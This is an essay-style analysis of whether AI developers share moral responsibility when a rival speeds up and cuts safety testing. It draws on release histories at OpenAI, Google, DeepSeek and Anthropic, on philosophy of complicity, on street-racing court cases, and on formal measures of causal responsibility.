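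If the accounts are right, ChatGPT, perhaps the most influential AI release so far, was partly a response to a rumour that Anthropic was going to release a chatbot. The rumour was believable because Anthropic had built one in private, but Anthropic was holding it back. It would be perverse to hold Anthropic responsible for provoking OpenAI with a release it had decided not to make.

Someone who started the rumour carelessly, or to alarm OpenAI, would bear some responsibility. Believing the false rumour does little to excuse OpenAI. As far as is known, nobody deceived the company deliberately, and it could have prepared ChatGPT and waited to see whether Anthropic launched. Even if the rumour had been true, OpenAI would have had only a commercial reason to hurry.

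The case also complicates estimates of how much a launch adds to the chance that a rival speeds up. If rumours alone give a rival a 40 per cent chance of speeding up, and an actual launch raises this to 70 per cent, the launch has added only 30 percentage points. A laboratory that keeps its work secret may still provoke rivals through rumours, and it may reduce this danger by credibly announcing that it will not launch before a certain date.

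False or exaggerated reports can also benefit the people who repeat them. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When a company names a rival's project as its reason for hurrying, outsiders need to check whether the project exists and whether it changed the company's plans.

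### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. Anyone could download it. A week later, as technology shares fell, Altman called R1 impressive and said it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor. He also wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

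Altman, who set OpenAI's schedule, was directly promising to speed up releases because of a rival's product. The releases themselves are weaker evidence that R1 sped OpenAI up. OpenAI launched a new model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January, and Altman had repeated this three days before R1 appeared. In February, Altman promised that GPT-5, a larger model, would arrive within months, but it slipped to August.

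OpenAI may have brought other products forward without saying so, but the clearest visible changes were in how much it shared. In February it began to show users more of its models' step-by-step reasoning, as R1 did. In August it released models that anyone could download, after Altman admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Neither change shows that OpenAI developed more powerful systems sooner.

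There is some evidence that OpenAI tested its new models for less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some staff and outside testers were given only days to look for dangers, when they had once had months. People who knew about the testing blamed competition from several companies, including Meta, Google and Musk's xAI, so DeepSeek can't have been responsible for all of the change. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient.

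The same month, OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the danger had really changed, saying publicly what it was doing, and judging that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Any developer that has read this policy will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen OpenAI's reaction.

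DeepSeek does not appear to have intended to affect OpenAI's release schedule. It had set off a price war among Chinese companies in 2024 with an earlier model, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that this was accidental. By January 2025 he knew that cheap models made competitors react, but the earlier competitors had reacted by cutting prices. That gave him little warning that an American company would shorten its safety tests.

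American officials also used R1 to justify a decision it could not have caused. President Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and he did so on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. According to Transformer, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, then said R1 showed that the repeal was right.

### OpenAI's "code red" over Gemini 3

On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which outscored OpenAI's models on many tests. Thirteen days later, according to The Information and the Wall Street Journal, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, on shopping and health assistants, and on Pulse, a personal daily briefing. It asked some employees to change teams temporarily.

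The evidence that OpenAI responded is very good, because it had a plan before the event and changed it afterwards. It is less clear whether OpenAI released anything sooner. Its next model, GPT-5.2, came out on 11 December, but Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of its products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release and was not the reason for its timing. The company had been working on the model for months.

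Gemini 3 was also only part of the pressure on OpenAI. Google had reported 450 million monthly users of its Gemini app in July and 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 was released. So OpenAI would have had reason to worry about ChatGPT that winter even if the new model had disappointed.

The memo also does not show that OpenAI took more risk. Delaying advertising to make a chatbot faster and more reliable is a change in priorities that may not have endangered anyone. Google's response to ChatGPT three years earlier is more troubling, because it included faster ethical reviews and a greater tolerance for risk.

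Google meant to take customers from OpenAI, as any competitor would. This alarmed OpenAI, but it was in a poor position to complain because it had done more than anyone to make Google a competitor.

### How the cases compare

The table ranks the cases by how strongly the evidence shows that the first event changed what the responder did. Ranking them by added danger would give a different order, and only the first and fifth cases offer much evidence about that. ChatGPT comes first because Google changed its products, reviews and organisation within five months, after years of holding back. The rumour ranks above DeepSeek's R1 because OpenAI released ChatGPT in response to it, whereas the dates give little evidence that OpenAI did most of what Altman promised after R1.

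| Event and responder | Time to response | Best evidence | Main doubt | Did the first party want a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ChatGPT, then Bing; Google | Three weeks | Internal plans to accept more risk and shorten reviews | Google might have launched a chatbot within months anyway | Microsoft did; OpenAI probably did not |
| 2. Gemini 3; OpenAI | 13 days | A memo postponing other products | Google's app was already gaining users | Google wanted customers, not haste |
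| 3. AlphaGo against Lee Sedol; South Korea | Two days | The president named AlphaGo as the reason | The institute was already in preparation | No sign of it |
| 4. False rumour about Anthropic; OpenAI | Probably weeks | Two accounts of why OpenAI hurried | OpenAI was going to release a chatbot at some point | Anthropic had launched nothing |
| 5. DeepSeek's R1; OpenAI | One week | Altman's promise of earlier releases | The first release was already on the schedule | No sign of it |
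| 6. ChatGPT; Chinese regulators | About eight months | Softer final rules | Economic slump and American chip controls | No sign of it |
| 7. AlphaGo against Lee Sedol; China's plan | 16 months | Two advisers' testimony | Earlier Chinese programmes and the White House reports | No sign of it |
| 8. AlphaGo against Ke Jie; China's plan | Six weeks | Timing alone | Officials were drafting the plan before the match | No sign of it |

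## Complicity among competitors who share no plan

OpenAI's ChatGPT prompted Google to respond in 2022, and Google's Gemini 3 prompted OpenAI to respond three years later. Companies that react to each other take turns as first developer and responding rival, and each would prefer that the other slow down. People often compare them to drivers racing on a public road. If the comparison holds, each company may be complicit in the other's risk-taking, meaning that it is responsible for the other's wrong because it contributed to it or took part in it.

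Complicity matters most if a rival's free choice breaks the causal chain between the first developer and the harm. Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity* that Kadish, following Hart and Honoré, saw the legal doctrine as a way to hold helpers responsible for crimes they didn't cause. If nothing causes a free act, someone who helps a criminal can't have caused the crime, so the law needs a separate reason to hold the helper responsible. A first developer might therefore still be responsible as an accomplice even if it persuaded everyone that its rival's choice had broken the causal chain.

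However, the first developer can be complicit only if its rival has done wrong, which is not the case if the rival made an innocent mistake.

### Joining in a wrong and contributing to it

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. His account works well for crowds. In an example of Bazargan-Forward's, a villain asks local criminals for money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of small donations bring in far more than he needs. The murder would have happened without any one donation, so it is hard to say any single donor caused it. On Kutz's account each donor is complicit anyway, because each chose to take part.

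Rival AI companies have no such intention. A laboratory that hurries to beat Google does not see its haste as part of a task the two are carrying out together. Rivals are not complicit on Bazargan-Forward's own account either, since he holds that people can be liable for what others do at their behest, and no laboratory acts at its competitor's behest. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle so that knowingly participating in a collective wrong is enough for complicity. This would cover rivals only if competing with a reckless company counts as participating in its recklessness, which is the point in dispute.

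Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require less for complicity. They distinguish participating in a project, which people do from the inside, from contributing to it, which they can do from the outside. A householder who gives money to the Boy Scouts contributes to their project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin argue that someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit in it. In one of their examples, a wife wants to drug her husband so that she can see her lover, and a doctor who knows this prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. On their account the doctor is complicit, even though he has no interest in the affair and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to buy another.

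A developer that would prefer its rival to stay calm resembles this doctor, because it doesn't share the purpose of the person it influences. But the doctor knows what the wife will do. A developer that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a dangerous reaction doesn't know that it is contributing to one, though it may still be careless. OpenAI's founders were not complicit by this standard, because in 2015 they seem to have barely considered how Google would react.

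Lepora and Goodin say an accomplice's blame depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much the contribution matters, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Sharing the purpose must add to the blame without being necessary for it, since otherwise the doctor would deserve none. So a developer that shares none of its rival's purposes could still deserve serious blame if it knowingly made a catastrophe much more likely.

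American criminal law is more lenient. *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability* (Moore 2007) describes the standard doctrine, under which an accomplice must have the purpose of aiding the crime, and knowing that one is aiding it isn't enough. Few first developers would meet that condition, even if a rival's haste were a crime.

### Whether complicity adds anything to causation

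Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices always make a causal difference, and make it through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. A client who pays a hitman causes a killing. Gardner thinks the chance that the hitman will change his mind matters no more causally than the chance that the wind will change after someone throws a ball. Even so, only the hitman is a killer, while the client commits the different wrong of contributing to a killing.

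Moore thinks criminal law does not need a separate category for accomplices, because if a person causes a harm through somebody else's act, the law can hold them responsible for causing it. Bazargan-Forward agrees about ordinary cases. Like Blomberg, he thinks a person who kills through a friend is responsible on the same basis as one who kills with a machine that is equally likely to succeed.

Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, replies that contributing to a result directly is a different kind of causal contribution from contributing through another person. One person can also commit two wrongs at once, one as a principal and one as an accomplice. Duff, in *Is Accomplice Liability Superfluous?*, objects that even if Moore is right about what accomplices do, the difference between intending a crime and merely foreseeing it may still justify a separate doctrine of accomplice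 liability.

When a developer has provoked its rival, this dispute is mostly about what to call the developer's responsibility. Gardner and Moore would both ask whether the developer helped cause the rival's haste and whether the developer was at fault. The developer gains little by proving that it was not an accomplice if it was an ordinary cause of the danger.

### Three street races

Bazargan-Forward describes someone who lends a car for a street race but does not take part in it. Courts have disagreed about what a driver in such a race owes when his opponent crashes.

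A man challenged another driver, Root, to a race at night on a rural Pennsylvania highway. They drove at 70 to 90 miles per hour, where the limit was 50. Root was ahead and in his own lane as the road narrowed towards a bridge. The challenger pulled out to pass, hit a truck head-on and died. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter, but Chief Justice Jones (1961), in *Commonwealth v. Root*, reversed the conviction. Jones agreed that Root had driven recklessly but held that his driving was not a direct enough cause of the death, because Root had done nothing to force the other man across the line. In an earlier race, by contrast, a driver had cut sharply in front of his opponent and sent the other car into a tree.

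Jones worried about what would follow if criminal courts used the looser test of causation from the law of negligence. Under that test, a truck driver's employer once had to pay because a passing car hit a girl as she walked around the double-parked truck. If she had died, the same test might have made the truck driver guilty of manslaughter. Jones added that Root would have escaped conviction even under the looser test, since the dead man had seen the danger and recklessly made it worse.

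Justice Eagen dissented, pointing out that the accident would not have happened without the race. He called the attempt to pass "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation". A driver who agrees to race should expect his opponent to try to get ahead.

The Supreme Court of Iowa rejected the Pennsylvania rule in 1982. Two acquaintances, Michael McFadden and Matthew Sulgrove, had met by chance while driving on a busy street in Des Moines. McFadden repeatedly blocked Sulgrove's attempts to pass, and at one point a witness saw them side by side at 70 to 75 miles per hour in a 40 zone. Sulgrove then lost control, crossed into the oncoming lanes and hit another car. McFadden's car did not touch either one. The crash killed Sulgrove and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger in the other car.

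In *State v. McFadden*, Justice Allbee (1982) upheld McFadden's convictions for both deaths. He saw no need for a stricter test of causation in criminal cases, because the prosecution already had to prove that the defendant was reckless and that the harm was foreseeable. McFadden argued, correctly, that Sulgrove had been driving recklessly before they met. Allbee answered that the trial judge could reasonably find that Sulgrove drove faster and more recklessly once he was competing. An AI developer that argued its rival was already rushing could expect the same answer.

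The trial judge had also found McFadden guilty as Sulgrove's accomplice, but that could not explain McFadden's guilt for Sulgrove's own death. Manslaughter means killing another person, so Sulgrove did not commit it by killing himself. A similar gap in accomplice liability helped Kennedy, who supplied the heroin in the English case. Allbee avoided it by treating McFadden himself as a cause of both deaths, much as Moore would.

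Delaware had treated racers as acting together. Robert Race and Ronald Bierczynski were driving separately to the same workplace. They came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles per hour, where the limit was 25. Race dropped back behind Bierczynski, lost control and slid into a car that Cecil Rogers, who was driving his daughter home, had stopped in the opposite lane. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the collision.

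In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), a jury awarded damages against two drivers, Bierczynski and Race. Justice Herrmann upheld the verdict because people who race on a highway act in concert. Each is liable to outsiders for the harm the other does, because each has "induced and encouraged" it. The two young men denied that they were racing, but Herrmann did not think the word mattered, since the jury could infer from their driving that they were competing, or that Bierczynski had kept up his speed to stop Race from passing.

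Of the three cases, *Root* is the least useful guide to AI. The man who died there had accepted the risk, but Faith Ellis and the Rogers family had no part in any race, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had none either. Root also faced a criminal penalty, while Bierczynski only had to pay damages, and damages are closer to what a developer might owe towards prevention. But these differences do not fully explain why the courts disagreed, because Iowa convicted McFadden of causing his opponent's death as well as the child's. Allbee found only one other drag-racing manslaughter case, from Georgia, that applied a test as strict as Pennsylvania's.

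### Whether AI companies are racing together

An earlier Iowa decision, *State v. Youngblut*, based a racer's guilt on his agreeing to race and then driving recklessly. The later decisions in Iowa and Delaware did not require proof of an agreement, because the drivers' conduct was enough. By that standard, AI companies look much like racers. They watch one another's releases, sometimes change their plans within days, and often call their competition a race.

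According to Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, two people share an intention to do something if, roughly, each intends that they do it together, each intends this partly because the other does, their plans fit together well enough, and both know all this. Opponents in a game can meet these conditions. Two chess players each try to win and hide their plans from each other, but both intend that they play a game of chess. Street racers can likewise share an intention to race.

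Unlike street racers, who need an opponent to have the contest they want, AI companies mostly do not want their rivals to compete. If an AI company's only serious rival closed, the company would get what it hoped for. Some founders may enjoy the competition, but their companies would carry on without it.

Even if two laboratories shared an intention to compete, that intention would not cover everything either did to win. Two boxers both intend to fight each other, but one is not complicit when the other hits the referee. A street race is different because the activity the racers intend is itself dangerous driving. Laboratories can compete on price, quality and even safety, so a laboratory can want to compete without wanting its rival to cut its tests short.

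AI companies are more like two prospectors who have found the same gold and are driving separately to register it, knowing the first to arrive gets everything. Each wants the other to fail, and each drives faster because he sees the other doing so. If one of them hits a child in a village, Kutz's account does not make the other complicit, because they were not doing anything together. But the other driver sped up knowing his rival would speed up in response, and the danger to the child was just as great as if they had been friends racing for fun. Lepora and Goodin's account better explains why he should share the responsibility.

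Mutual reactions can also multiply the effect of a small decision. Two laboratories might each respond to any cut in the other's testing by cutting half as much. If the first cuts a month, its rival cuts half a month, the first cuts another quarter of a month, and so on. In total they cut two months of testing, one and a third by the first laboratory and two-thirds by its rival. The first laboratory can be complicit only in the rival's two-thirds of a month. It chose its own extra third of a month, and it can hardly blame the rival for provoking that cut, since it started the exchange.

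Leaving a race can limit a driver's responsibility, but only if the other driver knows. Allbee remarked that if a racer slows down and his opponent sees this but keeps speeding, the first driver's racing may no longer count as a cause of a later crash. McFadden could not rely on this because, even if he slowed down, he did so only seconds before the collision. Allbee quoted an Oregon court's remark that a racer can't turn off his liability "like a light switch". A laboratory that delays a release to restore its full testing schedule, but tells no one, likewise gives its rivals no reason to relax. If it announces the delay and lets outsiders check it, it can argue much more strongly that it isn't responsible for what its rivals do next.

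### The duty to organise

A laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers without making anyone else more careful. An agreement with its rivals might achieve much more, but no laboratory can make one by itself. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people, with no leader and no way of making decisions, could be morally responsible for failing to act. In one of her cases, passengers in a subway car watch one man kill another, though together they could easily have stopped him. Held thought the passengers could be responsible, because any reasonable person would have seen what to do.

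Held also considered bystanders who disagree about how to rescue a man trapped in a collapsed building. They may not be responsible for failing to take the best course, since it was not obvious. But they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could choose a course. Later philosophers, including Stephanie Collins, have treated this as each individual's duty to take steps towards forming such a group and to respond to the steps others take.

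AI companies resemble the bystanders at the collapsed building because they disagree about how to make powerful AI safe. But they have much less excuse for being disorganised, since there are only a few leading companies, their executives know one another, and they have had years to talk. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. They do not show each other unreleased models there, and Musk's xAI is not a member. Competition law may forbid some agreements to hold back products, but that is a reason for the companies to ask governments for permission rather than avoid the subject.

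### The proposals of 2026

Hassabis and Musk both proposed ways to organise in July 2026. Hassabis called for a standards body that the industry would pay for and the American government would oversee. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, laboratories would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis said the leaders of the other major laboratories agreed with him in broad terms, and he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

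Musk suggested a looser arrangement, in which the leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give one another a week or two to examine new models before release. The government would act only if a company ignored a problem that its competitors had found. He said he was willing to put aside his quarrel with Altman to do this.

Musk's plan would use the companies' technical knowledge, but it might also make them hurry. A company that learned during a review that its competitor was ahead could react two weeks earlier than it otherwise would. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how capable the other teams are usually makes a race more dangerous. Hassabis's plan carries less of this risk because a separate body with a mostly independent board would run the tests.

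Laboratories could go further and agree that none of them will build a model above a set level of capability without first showing adequate safeguards. They would need a measure of capability that is hard to game.

If the limit applied to how well a model predicts text, a laboratory could stay below it and turn to more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results and can make them more capable without improving their text prediction. A limit on the wrong quantity could therefore fail to slow the race.

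### Refusing a workable agreement

An agreement is workable if enough rivals would join it, outsiders could check that they complied, and it would lower the risk without burdening its members more than they could bear. Suppose such an agreement takes effect only when every leading laboratory signs, and one refuses. The others would have slowed down, but they carry on instead.

Keeping quiet about a wrong is hard to classify as complicity. The two main accounts base complicity on causal contribution or intentional participation, and *Silence as complicity and action as silence* points out that silence seems to be neither. Refusing to sign has a clearer effect, because the other laboratories' plans depend on the answer.

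Gardner holds that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice. He sees the main limit as practical, since people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, and can often leave prevention to a parent, a teacher or the police. A laboratory that refuses to sign an agreement can take little refuge in that limit, because nobody else can sign for it. Moore denies that failing to prevent something is a way of causing it, but Gardner notes that he still counts it as a way of being an accomplice. On either view, a laboratory that knowingly blocked a workable agreement could be complicit in the recklessness that the agreement would have prevented. On Kutz's account, the laboratory would not be complicit, because complicity requires a participatory intention and the laboratory has declined to act together with the others. This is a good reason to doubt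 that such an intention is necessary.

The other laboratories would still be responsible for rushing, because each could slow down without an agreement. Gardner imagines kidnappers who tell a captive that if he won't torture one person, they will torture a hundred and it will be his fault. Gardner thinks the kidnappers are partly right, but that the torture would obviously be their fault too. Similarly, a laboratory that threatens to race unless everyone accepts its terms can't put all the responsibility on whoever refuses.

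A laboratory may also have good reasons to refuse a proposed limit. The leader might propose one just above the level of its own best model toprevent others from catching up. A challenger that rejected those terms and offered fairer ones would not be complicit in the leader's recklessness. Held's duty to help the group reach a decision doesn't require accepting the first proposal. A laboratory that thinks a proposed limit measures the wrong thing can fulfil that duty by explaining why and offering to work on a better measure. If it finds fault with every measure and never proposes one of its own, it is in effect refusing to help the group decide.

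A laboratory's response to a fair offer also shows whether its usual excuse is sincere. Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that if he does not sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner answers that other people's sales could justify the dealer's only if he sold weapons in order to prevent those sales. Laboratories often say that they hurry because less careful rivals would otherwise win. If that is their reason, they should welcome an agreement that slows those rivals on equal terms. A laboratory that rejects such an agreement without proposing an alternative is probably hurrying for some other reason.

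## Dividing responsibility when an acceleration had several causes

A laboratory that hurries is often reacting to several competitors at once. People who knew about OpenAI's shorter safety tests, for example, blamed several rivals for the change. Each of those rivals could reply that OpenAI would have shortened its tests anyway because of the others. Anyone who wants to hold one of them responsible has to answer that reply, and then say how large that company's share of the responsibility is.

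### Two launches on the same day

The usual way to find out whether an act caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it works well when there is a single trigger. In the imagined case of the laboratories Alder and Birch, Birch cancels safety tests that it would have finished if Alder had not launched its model. Alder's launch therefore passes the but-for test, as does Birch's own decision to cancel.

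Suppose a third laboratory, Cedar, launches an equally impressive model on the same day, and either launch alone would have made Birch cancel its tests. The cancellation is then overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes, each sufficient to produce it. Alder can truthfully say that Birch would have cancelled anyway because of Cedar, and Cedar can say the same about Alder. By the but-for test, neither launch caused the cancellation, yet Birch would have finished its tests if neither laboratory had launched.

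Fischer and Ravizza's *The Inevitable* (1992) gives a case with the same structure. Charlie and Betty, who don't know about each other, shoot the president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If Betty's shot excused Charlie, Charlie's shot would also excuse Betty, and nobody would be even partly responsible for the death.

The but-for test also creates bad incentives because it limits what an injurer can owe, as Lando and Schweizer (2021) note in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*. If Alder expects Cedar to launch carelessly, Alder can expect to owe nothing for doing the same, and Cedar can reason the same way about Alder.

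A better test is whether an action is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", or NESS. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) builds on this test. Alder's launch and Birch's decision to react are together enough to cancel the tests, whatever Cedar does, but Birch's decision alone is not. Alder's launch is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Cedar's. But the NESS test gives only a yes or a no, so it can't settle anyone's share of responsibility.

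### Two ways to put a number on a cause

Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, complained that philosophers had done too little work on partial responsibility for outcomes. Computer scientists have been more willing to quantify it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. In its opening example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but each remaining vote would have been if five voters had switched sides, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, *k* would have been 0 and each of the winning voters would have scored 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people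 assign responsibility.

Alder's launch would be decisive only if Cedar stayed quiet. That is one change, so *k* is 1, and Alder and Cedar score 1/2 each. Birch scores 1, because its tests go ahead unless it decides to cancel them.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation, works differently. The calculation adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order. A party gets credit for the whole outcome when its arrival completes a set of parties sufficient for the outcome, and its share is its average credit over all the orders. With only Alder and Birch there are two orders, and each party completes the set in one of them, so each gets 1/2. With Cedar there are six orders. Birch completes the set in the four orders where at least one of the others comes before it. Alder does so only in the order Birch, Alder,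 Cedar, and Cedar only in the order Birch, Cedar, Alder. Birch therefore gets 2/3, and Alder and Cedar get 1/6 each.

| Triggers for Birch's decision | Chockler and Halpern: each trigger | Chockler and Halpern: Birch | Shapley: each trigger | Shapley: Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two, either enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Five, any one enough | 1/5 | 1 | 1/30 | 5/6 |
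| Two, both needed | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The measures disagree because they measure different things. Chockler and Halpern measure how close each act came to being decisive, and their scores need not add up to a fixed total. The Shapley value divides a total of 1 among the parties, so one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. When a second trigger appears, the two launches become replaceable but Birch does not, so part of the share Alder loses goes to Birch.

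Birch gets 2/3 because it was indispensable, and a faulty switch in its place would have got the same share, so the figure doesn't support screening. The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the parties. If Alder is the only trigger, its share drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when Birch's directors and investors must both approve the cancellation and are counted separately, although Alder has done exactly the same thing.

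Chockler and Halpern's measure also has a weakness. When one trigger comes before the other, the score can depend on which hypothetical situations the model includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if the model includes a situation in which she doesn't throw and Billy misses, and 1/2 if that situation is excluded as unreasonable. Similarly, if Birch cancels its tests on Monday because of Alder, and Cedar launches on Thursday, Alder's score depends on whether we may suppose that Birch would have ignored Cedar.

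*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) would hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. It compares them to two assassins who fire at once, where it seems unimportant which bullet lands first. That is a reasonable view of how badly each assassin behaved, but an odd view of who did the killing. Cedar can fairly say that it didn't cause a decision Birch had made three days earlier.

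### Why these numbers don't measure blame

None of these researchers claims to measure moral blame. Chockler and Halpern leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives. They think Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging him morally also requires considering what else he could have done. Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" for a similar reason. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of such methods, cautions that the numbers may have no meaning of their own and serve only to rank causes.

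Chockler and Halpern define an agent's "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility it should expect to bear, given its beliefs before it acts. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks the live rifle is equally likely to be anyone's, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

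Alder could calculate its degree of blame before a launch. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its launch alone would make Birch cancel, a 30 per cent chance that Cedar's launch the same day would have been enough too, and a 20 per cent chance that Birch won't react. Its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.65. If Alder's beliefs were more optimistic because it had avoided finding out, a critic could base the calculation on the beliefs it ought to have had, as a lawyer might with a doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure. But the result doesn't measure how angry people should be with Alder, because it would be 0.65 whether Alder launched to save lives in an epidemic or to please the audience at a trade fair.

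### Bringing forward what would have happened anyway

Often a rival would eventually have sped up even without the launch. If Birch would have done so two years later, Alder is responsible for at most the effects of those two years. Suppose that Birch's most powerful system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if Birch builds it in 2030, and a 3 per cent chance if Birch builds it in 2032, after two more years of safety research. Alder's launch then added two percentage points of risk, and the other three would have existed without it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's share of responsibility for Google's haste after ChatGPT depends on whether Google would otherwise have waited a few months or several years.

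Mu and Najib make this kind of subtraction before dividing responsibility. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, one would have failed to stop 20 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, so they would still have crashed 12 per cent of the time. Mu and Najib therefore divide only the avoidable 0.88. They assign 0.64 to the car with the better brakes and 0.24 to the other, because the first had more power to prevent the crash.

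Hastening a catastrophe can do great harm even if it would have happened anyway. Every killing brings forward a death that would have come eventually, and that does not excuse murder. If a catastrophe were certain to kill everyone, and a launch brought it forward by two years, about eight billion people would together lose up to 16 billion years of life.

Fischer and Ravizza help explain why "it would have happened anyway" is sometimes a good answer. In their case Missile, Elizabeth has fired a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it onto a different part of the city. She may be responsible for where in the city it lands, but not for its hitting Washington. In Assassin, Sam decides to kill the mayor. Unknown to him, his friend Jack has put a device in his brain that would make him do it if he wavered. Sam kills the mayor without wavering, so the device stays idle. He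 couldn't have prevented the mayor's death either, but he is responsible for it.

Their test keeps what actually happened and removes any backup that was never triggered. Without Jack's device, the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired. Elizabeth's missile is already in the air, so it stays, and Washington is hit whatever Joan does. A developer is in Joan's position if its rival had already ordered the chips and set the date for a faster programme. It is in Sam's position if the only other threat was a competitor who might have launched but didn't. Then the developer can be to blame for prompting its rival to speed up, though the risk it added is still only the risk beyond what the competitor would have caused.

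Fischer and Ravizza also hold that people aren't responsible for something if they bring it about *solely* because they believe they can't prevent it. This exception doesn't cover Altman, because although he thought in 2015 that nobody could stop the development of AI, he also wanted somebody other than Google to develop it first.

### When neither laboratory holds back

Overdetermination can involve failures to act as well as launches. Suppose Birch will restore its safety tests only if Alder and Cedar both postpone their next models, and neither does. If only one of them had postponed, Birch still would not have restored its tests.

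In *The Causal and the Moral*, Sartorio (2003) describes a chemical leak that will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. They can't communicate, and each decides to go on reading a magazine. Sartorio argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion, because pressing one button would not have prevented it. The cause was that the two buttons were not both pressed. Each worker shares responsibility for that, and so for the explosion.

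Sartorio concludes that people can be responsible for an outcome they didn't cause if they are responsible for something that did cause it. Responsibility passes from the cause to the outcome only if, roughly, the person could have foreseen the outcome. On this view, Alder and Cedar can share responsibility for Birch's missing tests, even though neither could have saved the tests alone.

In a second version of Sartorio's case, the other button is automatic and gets stuck. The remaining worker behaves just as badly, but Sartorio thinks he is not responsible for the explosion, because the mechanical failure made his own failure irrelevant. The worker is therefore responsible when the other failure is a person's bad choice but not when it is a mechanical fault, which is the reverse of what defenders of screening would expect. Similarly, Alder could say that postponing its model was pointless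 if a software fault had published Cedar's by accident, but not merely because Cedar was behaving as badly as Alder was.

Sartorio reports that the philosopher Derek Parfit seems to have thought that replacing a person with a mechanism makes no moral difference in such cases. The worker in the first room knows and does the same things in both versions, so it is hard to see why he should feel less guilty in one. Those who think luck can't affect blame would blame him equally in both, but for ignoring the button rather than for the explosion. On that view, Alder's decision also looks no better, unless Alder knew about the software fault.

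### How far back responsibility goes

DeepMind's sale to Google prompted Musk and Altman to found OpenAI, and OpenAI trained the people who left to found Anthropic. A rumour about Anthropic seems to have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, and that release led Google to move faster. If first developers are responsible for how others respond, DeepMind might seem responsible for all of these events, including the resulting pressure on itself.

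One answer is that responsibility fades as events become harder to foresee, though this doesn't happen at a steady rate. In 2010, nobody at DeepMind could have predicted ChatGPT. By the time DeepMind was sold, Musk had tried to buy it, so a competing laboratory with his money was much easier to imagine than in 2010. OpenAI's founders were competing with other laboratories for researchers, so they could have guessed that some of their own would leave one day, but hardly that seven would leave together and build a leading competitor. This answer also sets no clear limit on responsibility, because even a vague prospect of a very large harm deserves some thought.

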